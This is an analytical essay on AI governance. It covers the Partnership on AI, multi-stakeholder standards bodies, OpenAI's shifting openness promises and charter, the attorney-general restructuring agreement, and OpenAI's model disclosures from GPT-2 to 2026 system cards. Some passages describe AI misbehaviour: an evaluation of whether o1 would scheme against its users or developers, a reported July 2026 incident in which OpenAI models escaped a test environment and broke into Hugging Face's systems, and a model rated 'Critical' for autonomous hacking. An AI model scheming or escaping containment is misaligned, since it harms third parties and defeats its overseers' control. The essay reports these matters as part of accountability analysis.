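Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, made the same point about time to VentureBeat. She said the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years and that members were beginning to make "incremental choices" because of it. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She added that work on fairness had influenced some companies but declined to name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. DeepMind later adopted a living-wage rule for data workers, which gives some support to her call for patience.

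The resignation brought press coverage, and Lyons had to defend the Partnership in public. There is no sign that it changed the Partnership's position on facial recognition. A single departure from a body of more than 100 members does limited damage, especially when better-known groups such as Amnesty stay. Access Now could still reach the companies. In a 2025 campaign, it reported that Meta and Microsoft had replied to its questions about human rights, and Microsoft promised to share a summary of an outside review it had commissioned.

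Companies can leave too. Baidu, the search company, joined in 2018 as the Partnership's first and only Chinese member and left in 2020, citing the membership fee and its own finances. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* relays Wired's estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002 percent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Experts thought tension between the United States and China was a likelier reason.

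A company that leaves the Partnership no longer has to keep even the loose promises in the tenets, and the Partnership's standards then cover less of the industry. Losing a charity doesn't reduce that coverage, so a body that wants to write rules for an industry has more reason to keep its companies happy than to satisfy its critics.

A company that sets up its own panel of outsiders has even more control. In spring 2019 Google announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*, thousands of employees called for her removal over her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved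 the council just over a week after forming it.

The protest succeeded in ending the council, but the result was less outside oversight. Google said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions and did not promise a replacement. Google's employees and managers had also disagreed about who could speak for the public, a question that a company decides for itself when it picks the panel.

### The Partnership takes a side

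The Partnership was much more decisive about PATTERN, the risk tool used in US federal prisons. A 2018 law required the attorney general to develop a tool for deciding who could be released early, which led to PATTERN (Cyphert, 2020, *Reprogramming Recidivism*). In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through prisons, Attorney General William Barr told the prison service to consider PATTERN scores when choosing whom to move to home confinement. Anyone who scored above "minimum" risk would not get priority.

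*Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* (Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova, 2020) set out the Partnership's case on 30 April against using PATTERN to decide which prisoners to send home early during the pandemic. The tool predicted whether someone would be arrested again, often for a minor offence, but officials treated this as a measure of danger to the public. Nobody had tested it on people sent home early during a pandemic. It also ignored illness, so a young prisoner with diabetes and several petty offences could lose priority to a healthier one. The Partnership recalled in *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse* that an earlier version had given a "minimum" score to 7 percent of Black men and 30 percent of white men.

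The legitimacy objection fits this case badly, since the Partnership publicly supported opponents of the tool, PATTERN. But its members had not negotiated this position. Staff and research fellows write such papers, and the Partnership stated that the content did not reflect the views of any particular member. The paper was also less sweeping than its title suggests, because it allowed that PATTERN might still be useful for its original purpose of guiding rehabilitation programmes.

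Others had objected before the Partnership did. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wrote to Barr on 3 April, nearly four weeks earlier, in *The use of the PATTERN risk assessment in prioritizing release* (2020). The ACLU's *Coalition letter on the use of the PATTERN risk assessment* (2020) records that the ACLU joined this appeal, so at least one Partnership member had already taken the same side without the Partnership's help. The Partnership added statistical detail, which may have helped campaigners but placed no requirement on any company.

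In the same year, the Partnership opposed a government's tool and took no position on facial recognition, which its members sold. Lyons said it judged each issue by where it could have the most effect. We would also expect this contrast if member companies' commercial interests limited the positions it took. Two cases can't settle which explanation is right, but the Partnership's supporters would have a stronger argument if they could name a product that a large member had stopped selling because of the Partnership.

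### What happened in other fields

Other industries have had bodies like the Partnership since the 1990s, when companies and campaigners began to set joint standards on sweatshops, timber and mining. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), which draws on ten years of research into 40 of these bodies, concludes that "this grand experiment has failed" as a way of protecting human rights.

They found problems with everything an outsider needs to influence standards. Among the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98 percent included both industry and civil society on it, but only 13 percent included the people the standards were meant to protect. Under majority or consensus rules, reformers usually needed companies' support to pass anything important. The procedures were long and technical, so a side with more money and staff could wait for the other to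 give up. Most initiatives did not require unannounced inspections, and when a body found serious abuse, the member responsible could withdraw.

The standards were often weak. Of eight well-known supply-chain initiatives, more than half mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required members to pay a living wage by a fixed date. As written, DeepMind's rule for data workers is stricter than most of these standards.

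An earlier survey by the Kenan Institute for Ethics, *The New Regulators* (2018), found that in 40 percent of initiatives, one group, such as companies or civil society, had at least twice as many seats on the governing body as any other. One in five initiatives had no power to punish members that broke the rules. The Partnership's evenly divided board is more balanced than many, which suggests that an equal number of seats is not enough.

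MSI Integrity's verdict is harsher than its evidence strictly supports. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people concerned, so the effects of most of the others are unknown but may still exist. Bennett Freeman, who helped found several such bodies, replied in *Rethinking MSIs*, published by Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, that abuses that never took place are hard to count. He argued that the founders meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, not replace them. He also conceded serious flaws, such as the absence of trade unions from the board of the Fair Labor Association, which deals with workers' rights.

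The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. MSI Integrity accepts that these bodies are good places to learn, experiment and build trust, and Freeman accepts that laws are needed as well. This roughly matches the Partnership's record, in which outsiders have contributed most by supplying knowledge.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), one of Freeman's examples, goes much further than the Partnership on monitoring. Launched in 2008, it deals with how technology companies respond when governments demand censorship or users' data. Its members include companies, academics, investors and civil society groups. GNI's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) describes how it assessed 11 companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, in 2021 and 2022.

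Accredited assessors spent up to six months on each company, reading internal documents and interviewing staff. They held 114 interviews and examined 88 cases, 68 of them in response to suggestions from GNI's non-company members. Their confidential reports went to a board of 12 non-company and 10 company members, who questioned each company. The company's representatives then left the room while the board voted in secret on whether it was making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles, "with improvement over time". Companies must report within a year on how they have responded to the recommendations.

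This is a form of third-party audit, a check of a company's conduct by an outside body with access to non-public evidence. The company still has much control over the process. It chooses its assessor from the accredited pool, agrees the price, and settles the final list of cases with the assessor, who must explain why any case that outsiders proposed was left out. Companies can withhold trade secrets and legal advice, and US law forbids them to disclose some national security orders. In 2021–2022, all the assessors told the board they had seen enough to do their work.

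Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) announced that all 11 companies in that round had passed. So had the five assessed in 2015–2016, according to the Global Network Initiative (2016), and the three founding companies before them. Access Now, then called Access, praised the founding companies' round in *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. The companies may have been doing well, but a test of good faith and improvement is easy to pass, and GNI says its assessment does not judge how a company handled any individual case. As Downs and colleagues argued about treaties, we can learn little from a perfect record until we know how much the rules require.

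Cooperation is also easier in GNI because companies and human rights groups may both want to resist a government's demand for, say, a dissident's emails. Freeman notes that GNI's principles don't cover how companies use customers' data for their own purposes, where the two would more often oppose each other. Standards for AI mostly concern the companies' own products, so outside assessors would probably meet more resistance. Still, Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to both bodies. They have let assessors read internal documents for GNI, so they can't easily argue that confidentiality rules out anything similar for AI.

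### Pressure without a seat

Outsiders can influence a company without joining an industry body. Cihon, Schuett and Baum make the fullest case for this in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021). They consider nine kinds of actor, from managers, workers and investors to journalists and governments, and argue that these have the most influence when they act together. For example, press coverage and worker protests reinforced each other in pushing Google to withdraw from Project Maven.

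Their example of facial recognition bears directly on Access Now's complaint. In 2020 Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped supplying the technology to police after pressure from nonprofits, the public and governments. Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts in June, during mass protests over racial justice, while the Partnership still had no position. The protests are the most obvious cause, although years of earlier research and campaigning by nonprofits probably contributed. The companies gave up sales, at least for a time, which is more than the Partnership's members are known to have done because of its guidance.

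Cihon and colleagues chose cases in which outsiders had some success, and did not estimate how often such pressure fails. Etulain, Barry and Horváth give a rough idea in their evaluation, done for the donors, of the ethics fund that Ito helped to run. They found that about one in four of its 39 grantees could link explicit changes in policy or practice to their work. These changes included assessments of bias in AI systems at Amazon and HSBC, and a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts. The grantees reported their own successes, so the true share may be lower, though the evaluators also heard that effects on technology companies might be under-reported. Grantees found companies harder to reach than public officials.

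In 2018, one of Ochigame's colleagues asked whether the lab should give the money it spent on the Partnership to groups already working on criminal justice. The results give that idea some support. A group that campaigns from outside can choose its own demands, but it loses the chance to hear how companies work and to advise them early. That chance may matter more for technical problems, such as documenting a model, than for a dispute over whether a product should exist.

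Governments can strengthen outsiders in either position. The University of Denver's Korbel School suggests that public funding for civil society groups can reduce companies' influence over joint bodies, and that the prospect of regulation can push companies to take part seriously. Access Now's resignation letter reflects a similar judgement that, as more governments became willing to ban facial recognition, the group's time was better spent on them.

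## What did OpenAI promise about openness, and could anyone enforce it?

OpenAI wrote its own promises and has revised them several times since 2015, whereas no single member of the Partnership on AI can rewrite the partnership's tenets. OpenAI's name makes it easy to remember its earliest promises as stronger than they were.

### The launch announcement and the emails behind it

In December 2015 OpenAI announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code. It also promised to share its patents, "if any", with the world and to collaborate freely with other institutions.

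The promise to share patents is the firmest of these. OpenAI would clearly break it by patenting a method and charging others to use it, but could keep a method secret without breaking it, because there would be no patent to share. The promise to encourage publication is weaker, though it did have some content, since a manager who told a researcher to hide a result would hardly be encouraging publication. OpenAI never promised to publish everything, or to release model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter a model.

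The announcement was partly meant to recruit researchers. Three days before the launch, Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had written that the message mainly had to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Fortune (2015) contrasted OpenAI's plans with corporate research, which was often published but ultimately served commercial interests.

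In private, the founders were already planning limits on openness. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, explained to Musk and the others why OpenAI should later share less. Someone had sent Musk an essay about a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to very powerful AI, and Sutskever accepted that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

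After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) published this exchange as evidence that he had never expected the company to give away its most advanced work. The passage quoted in the body of its post stops just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term", for recruitment purposes. The full sentence therefore justifies openness at first as serving OpenAI's own interests, and secrecy later on safety grounds.

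This doesn't amount to a plan to deceive people. In March 2016 a Wired fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He was evidently willing to tell a journalist about this reservation, but the launch announcement had not mentioned it. A researcher who joined in December 2015 because of the announcement could therefore reasonably have expected more openness than the founders had in mind.

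### Mission statements for the tax authorities

OpenAI's non-profit has to describe its mission or main activities in its yearly US tax return. Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 through 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Return | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI, as part of a larger community, and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" |
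| 2018 | The sentence about the larger community and open sharing is gone |
| 2021 | OpenAI now aims to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself |
| 2022 | The AI it builds should be AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | A single sentence remains: the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

Willison points out that the tax authority can use this statement to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. Losing the exemption would be a severe penalty, but it is a poor tool for enforcing openness because OpenAI wrote only that it "want[ed]" to share its plans, and after 2018 its returns contained nothing about sharing.

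The 2024 version of the mission statement dropped the word "safely", possibly just to match OpenAI's 2018 charter. The remaining sentence is close to the charter's mission, and the charter's next sentence is about building "safe and beneficial" AI. The same edit removed the statement that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That phrase would have been awkward to keep, because by the end of 2024 OpenAI was proposing to free its business from the non-profit's control.

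### The 2018 charter

The charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It contains a forecast about publishing instead of a promise. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research, but it expected to publish less because of "safety and security concerns" and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

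This is franker than the 2015 announcement and close to what Sutskever had written privately. It is also very hard to break, because it commits OpenAI only to provide "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI", and almost anything free and useful would count. But the only reasons OpenAI gave for expecting to publish less were safety and security, so it could not use this passage to justify withholding a method to stop rivals from copying it.

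OpenAI also made a much more demanding promise, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding in the next two years.

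This stop-and-assist clause has far more depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, than anything in the Partnership's tenets. A company that kept it might have to give up the most valuable product in its industry. But under the charter, OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and committed to the right values. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who follow OpenAI's restructuring. If he was right, a rival of similar strength probably had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could still reply that it was ahead of the rival, or that the rival was reckless.

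For some years the charter had legal support inside the company. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" business under the non-profit's control, which limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their money. In a draft of the announcement, which Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's duty to the charter first, even at the expense of their financial stakes. It also said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received nothing. The agreements made it easier for OpenAI to keep its promise, since an investor who had signed one could hardly sue over lost profits, but they gave the public no way to enforce it.

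OpenAI's reason for the new structure was the cost of computing. OpenAI (2024) says it recognised this problem in 2017, when Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 and thought AGI might need up to $10 billion of hardware. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. The need for more money was a good reason to seek investors but a weaker reason to publish less, unless publishing would have put investors off, a possibility the charter doesn't mention.

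### Has OpenAI replaced the charter?

*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) lists five: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They don't include a commitment to publish research. Openness now mostly means access, or putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". OpenAI made the same argument against Musk in 2024, pointing to the hundreds of millions of people who used its free product.

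The stop-and-assist promise is also missing. In the closest passage, Altman expects "periods" when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before going further. This allows for a pause but does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

Altman explained part of the change. He now called OpenAI's worry in 2019 about releasing the weights of GPT-2 misplaced, but it had led OpenAI to what he called iterative deployment, in which society gets used to each new level of AI before the next arrives. He did not explain why the stop-and-assist promise was absent, although he promised in the same text to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

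Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, went further than the evidence by treating the new principles as an update of the 2018 ones and reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The April text neither withdraws nor mentions the charter. According to Not For Private Gain, the charter was still on OpenAI's website in early September 2026, with the stop-and-assist clause intact. Its introduction still presents it as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission".

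OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles for the same mission, and it seems to prefer the newer one. In a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) stated that five core principles guided its work and linked to the April text. That November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that, from a commercial perspective, "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. In 2018, OpenAI had feared competition close to AGI. The two views are compatible, because competition can be healthy at first and become dangerous as AGI gets closer. The November statement also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But it does not mention a plan to stop competing under certain conditions, which OpenAI would have had good reason to include if it still had one.

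### Musk v. Altman

Musk, as a founder and early donor, tried to hold OpenAI to its promises in court. He had left the board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In his first suit, in 2024, he alleged that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft while still claiming to work for humanity, as Fortune (2024) reported. A second suit, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in federal court in California in 2026. In it, Musk claimed breach of charitable trust, among other things, arguing that OpenAI had taken gifts for a charitable purpose and used them for something else.

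Musk lost in May 2026 because he had brought his claims too late. That finding did not settle whether OpenAI had broken any promise to him or to the public. On appeal, Musk would have to overcome the timing problem before a court reached that question.

The emails suggest why timing was a difficulty. In April 2018, Altman sent Musk the draft charter, including its forecast that OpenAI would publish less, and Musk answered "Sounds fine". Altman sent him the capped-profit announcement in March 2019, and Musk's only recorded request was that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company. In October 2022, when Musk saw that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch".

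The same emails would have weakened Musk's case on the merits, at least about openness, because he had agreed within weeks of the launch that OpenAI could become less open. But his private "Yup" could not release OpenAI from what it had told everyone else. A researcher who took a pay cut in 2016 because of the public announcement would not have seen that email and might have had a more sympathetic case, though a promise to encourage publishing probably would not support a lawsuit.

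The case did at least make OpenAI more transparent. The public learned about Sutskever's reasoning because of Musk's lawsuits, and the trial produced sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety decisions.

### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general are better placed than a donor to enforce a charity's promises. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in that state. OpenAI's non-profit is incorporated in Delaware, where by law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

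Both offices gained leverage when OpenAI needed to restructure. Under its December 2024 plan, the non-profit would have run charitable projects but lost control of the business. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI replied that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

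The two offices agreed not to object to this version in October 2025, in return for a list of conditions. The main ones in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are that:

- the non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them;
- on safety and security, those directors consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests;
- a safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow;
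- the company publishes the 2018 charter;
- the company reports publicly, at least once a year, on its progress towards the mission.

Unlike OpenAI's earlier promises, this agreement names a court to settle disputes, the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent. But only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the agreement, so it gives researchers and members of the public no right to sue under it.

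The agreement requires very little openness. OpenAI has to let its non-profit use the company's research and models, but it doesn't have to share them with anyone else. It could stop publishing research and still comply, as long as it kept the charter online and wrote its annual report.

The condition about the charter is also weaker than it first appears. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that the company would be "using the principles" in the charter. In the California agreement, OpenAI promises to publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC [public benefit corporation] will use". A court might read this as a promise to follow the principles, or only as a promise to keep the charter published. The agreement also requires 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, but these do not include changes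 to the charter's principles.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee, called the charter condition important and quoted a lawyer in Delaware's office calling it one of the key concessions. It also warned that the stop-and-assist clause would legally bind the company only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI has not done. If that is right, to enforce the clause an attorney general would have to argue that ignoring it breached the agreement or the non-profit directors' duty to the mission. Both arguments seem possible, but no court has tested either.

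The safety conditions have more force, and there is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Delaying a release costs money, so this may be a real constraint. But Not For Private Gain's report of his testimony gives no dates or reasons. The committee also had similar powers before the agreement, so it may have acted the same way without the agreement.

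In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that they did not need to stop it. Not For Private Gain therefore rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. The incident may not prove a breach, because the duty concerns what directors take into account, and directors who consider only the mission can still make bad decisions. To judge whether they breached it, an outsider would need to know what the directors and the committee knew and discussed. OpenAI has not published this, or the 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers.

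The non-profit's control of the company also depends on directors who sit on both boards. Kolter was the only non-profit director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one more non-profit director was not on the company's board, and had not yet done so by early September 2026. Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

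OpenAI had not published its first annual report by then either, though it was due that autumn. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in the report whether it still stood by the stop-and-assist clause and what it had done to prepare for using it. California's attorney general can ask before the report comes out, because the agreement requires the company's senior managers to be available for a meeting every quarter.

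## How much has OpenAI disclosed about its models in practice?

Since 2019 OpenAI has come to share much less of the research behind its leading models, including the papers, code, data and model weights that let other people study, run or rebuild them. It now reports much more about the risks it finds when it tests them. OpenAI forecast roughly this change in its 2018 charter, but it later gave a reason for secrecy that isn't in the charter.

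### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had built four versions, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights). OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but released only the smallest version because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

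OpenAI released the other versions over the next nine months. This was a staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and watches for misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI, give the timetable in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

| 2019 | Largest version available | What else OpenAI published |
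|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, and a simple program for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A first report on GPT-2's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four academic partners early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's news stories, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting machine-written text.

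The partners were not fully independent. OpenAI's template agreement required them to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it and to get written approval to publish, though OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later noted that testers in staged releases may fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results, and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets access.

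In Cornell's main experiment, 600 people each read one story that GPT-2 had written from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program had removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text from the stories. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear their story was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The version with 355 million parameters averaged 6.07, the one with 774 million averaged 6.72, and the largest averaged 6.91. The difference between the last two scores could have been due to chance.

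Many readers excused obvious mistakes because the story seemed plausible. But one objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said a machine had written it.

Researchers at Middlebury trained copies of GPT-2 on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts. The copies soon reproduced each ideology's vocabulary and arguments, with occasional lapses. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of their output, though it almost never labeled human writing as machine-generated.

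OpenAI also watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no evidence that they had, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Most of those involved seemed to have little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues warned that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals this way.

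These findings supported the final release, since the largest version seemed only slightly more persuasive than one that was already public. Holding it back was also becoming pointless because students at Brown University had published a similar model in August, partly to show that it was feasible. A student in Munich had also built one but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers.

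### Was the delay a publicity stunt?

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says the staged release "sparked debate". Critics said OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention and making it harder for other researchers to check its work.

Some evidence supports the first charge. Solaiman and colleagues themselves attributed the forum discussions of misuse to media coverage of the launch, so the announcement may have drawn more interest from potential abusers than a quiet release would have. In 2026 Altman called the original worry misplaced. But a company that only wanted headlines would have had little need to negotiate research agreements with four institutions or publish results suggesting that its largest model was not a great threat. OpenAI may have been sincerely worried and also enjoyed the attention.

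The second charge is partly right. A well-funded laboratory could build its own GPT-2, while a university group with little computing power had to wait or ask OpenAI for access. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built GROVER, argued that publishing large text generators helps people defend against them, because the best detector of a model's output is the model itself. OpenAI's experiments suggested otherwise. A detector it trained from a different kind of language model recognised text from the largest GPT-2 about 95 percent of the time. However, detectors worked best when trained on output from the larger versions of GPT-2. The sample texts that OpenAI published in May gave outsiders some of what they needed to train detectors without the weights.

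Nobody can tell how much harm the delay prevented. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the precautions worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, at least for amateurs, because a similar model was public from August and OpenAI had still seen no large-scale misuse by November.

By the end of 2019, anyone could download GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model, read about its risks and repeat many of the tests. OpenAI had published only part of the training data, along with a list of the 1,000 websites that supplied the most text.

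### GPT-4 and the new reason for secrecy

OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, the much larger model that followed in 2020, and instead sold access through an online service. It still published a detailed paper giving the model's size and the main sources of its training data.

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI withheld these details as well. The GPT-4 technical report ran to about a hundred pages, many of them on test results, but said it would not describe the model's architecture or size, the hardware and computing power used for training, how OpenAI had assembled the data, or the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

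Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was, for the time being, a more important reason than safety for withholding details of GPT-4. Anyone who relied on the charter's forecast in 2018 would have expected OpenAI to withhold only what was dangerous.

Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a company is withholding information for commercial or safety reasons, because the same secrecy serves both. In 2025, Google gave researchers both reasons for not disclosing how much computing power it had used. It argued that the figure could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help bad actors work out its methods.

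Some of what companies withhold is hard to justify on safety grounds, however. Naming the newspapers whose articles OpenAI had licensed for training, for example, would do little to help anyone build a weapon. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies also have a legal motive, because authors and publishers are suing AI developers over copyright. A company facing such lawsuits has good reason to say as little as possible about its data, whatever it believes about safety.

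### System cards

Along with the GPT-4 report, OpenAI published a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and known risks. The card described, for instance, how outside experts had tried to make the model help with dangerous chemistry. It came out four months before the first companies made their pledges to the White House, so those pledges cannot have started the practice.

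Later cards usually cover how often the model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists attempts to get around its safety training, and how it scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. They also include some outside testing. In a filing published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI stated that red-teamers had used unfinished versions of GPT-4o for several months before release. The o1 card included results from two independent organisations. METR tested how well the model could work on its own and do AI research, and Apollo tested whether it would scheme against its users or developers. But OpenAI reports such findings "where possible and relevant", and it decides what is relevant.

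OpenAI also decides which models get a card, and when. In February 2025 it launched deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its card. On 14 April it launched GPT-4.1 without a card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would not be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

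This explanation has some merit, since a model no more capable than those already on sale may add little risk, and testing takes time. But in February OpenAI had published a card for GPT-4.5, in which it reported no significant increase in risk over existing models (OpenAI, 2025). Less than seven weeks later, it treated a similar judgement as a reason not to publish a card for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

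In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety tests of powerful new models. The Frontier Model Forum's definition has the same weakness, because a company can decide whether a model counts as frontier by choosing what to compare it with. Google also had gaps in its disclosure. Stanford HAI reports that the company was significantly late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5.

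The missing card made no difference to how much OpenAI disclosed about its research. On 16 April OpenAI released two other models, o3 and o4-mini, with a full card, but *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of all that month's models as undisclosed.

The criticism had some effect. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with its models' scores on some of its safety tests, and promised to publish such results more often. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI's head of safety systems still maintained that the model's safety issues, though substantial, differed from those of frontier models. The hub makes it easier to follow a model after launch, whereas a card mostly describes the model on the day of its release. But OpenAI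 chooses the tests, and scores are a poor substitute for a description of how it tested the model and what went wrong.

### Open weights again

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Between those releases, it had published weights for other kinds of AI, such as the speech-recognition system Whisper.

A developer can't withdraw weights once people have downloaded them, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Before the release, OpenAI therefore trained the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the retrained model still fell short of the level it calls "High" risk. This was a more direct test than any it had run on GPT-2. OpenAI also disclosed the models' architecture and a figure for the computing time, but it did not publish the training data.

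These models were capable but not OpenAI's best. Two days later, the company launched GPT-5 without releasing its weights. In 2019, by contrast, it had eventually released the weights of the strongest language model it had announced.

OpenAI's early promises probably did not lead to the release. OpenAI had never promised to publish weights, and it had gone more than five years without doing so for a language model. A rival's success is a better explanation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model, and within two weeks Altman said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about publishing weights.

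### What the 2026 cards report

OpenAI's recent cards contain far more information about risk than anything it published in 2019. They also cover a wider range of products. For instance, in July 2026 OpenAI published a card for its GPT-Live voice models, one of which it planned to make the default for free users.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

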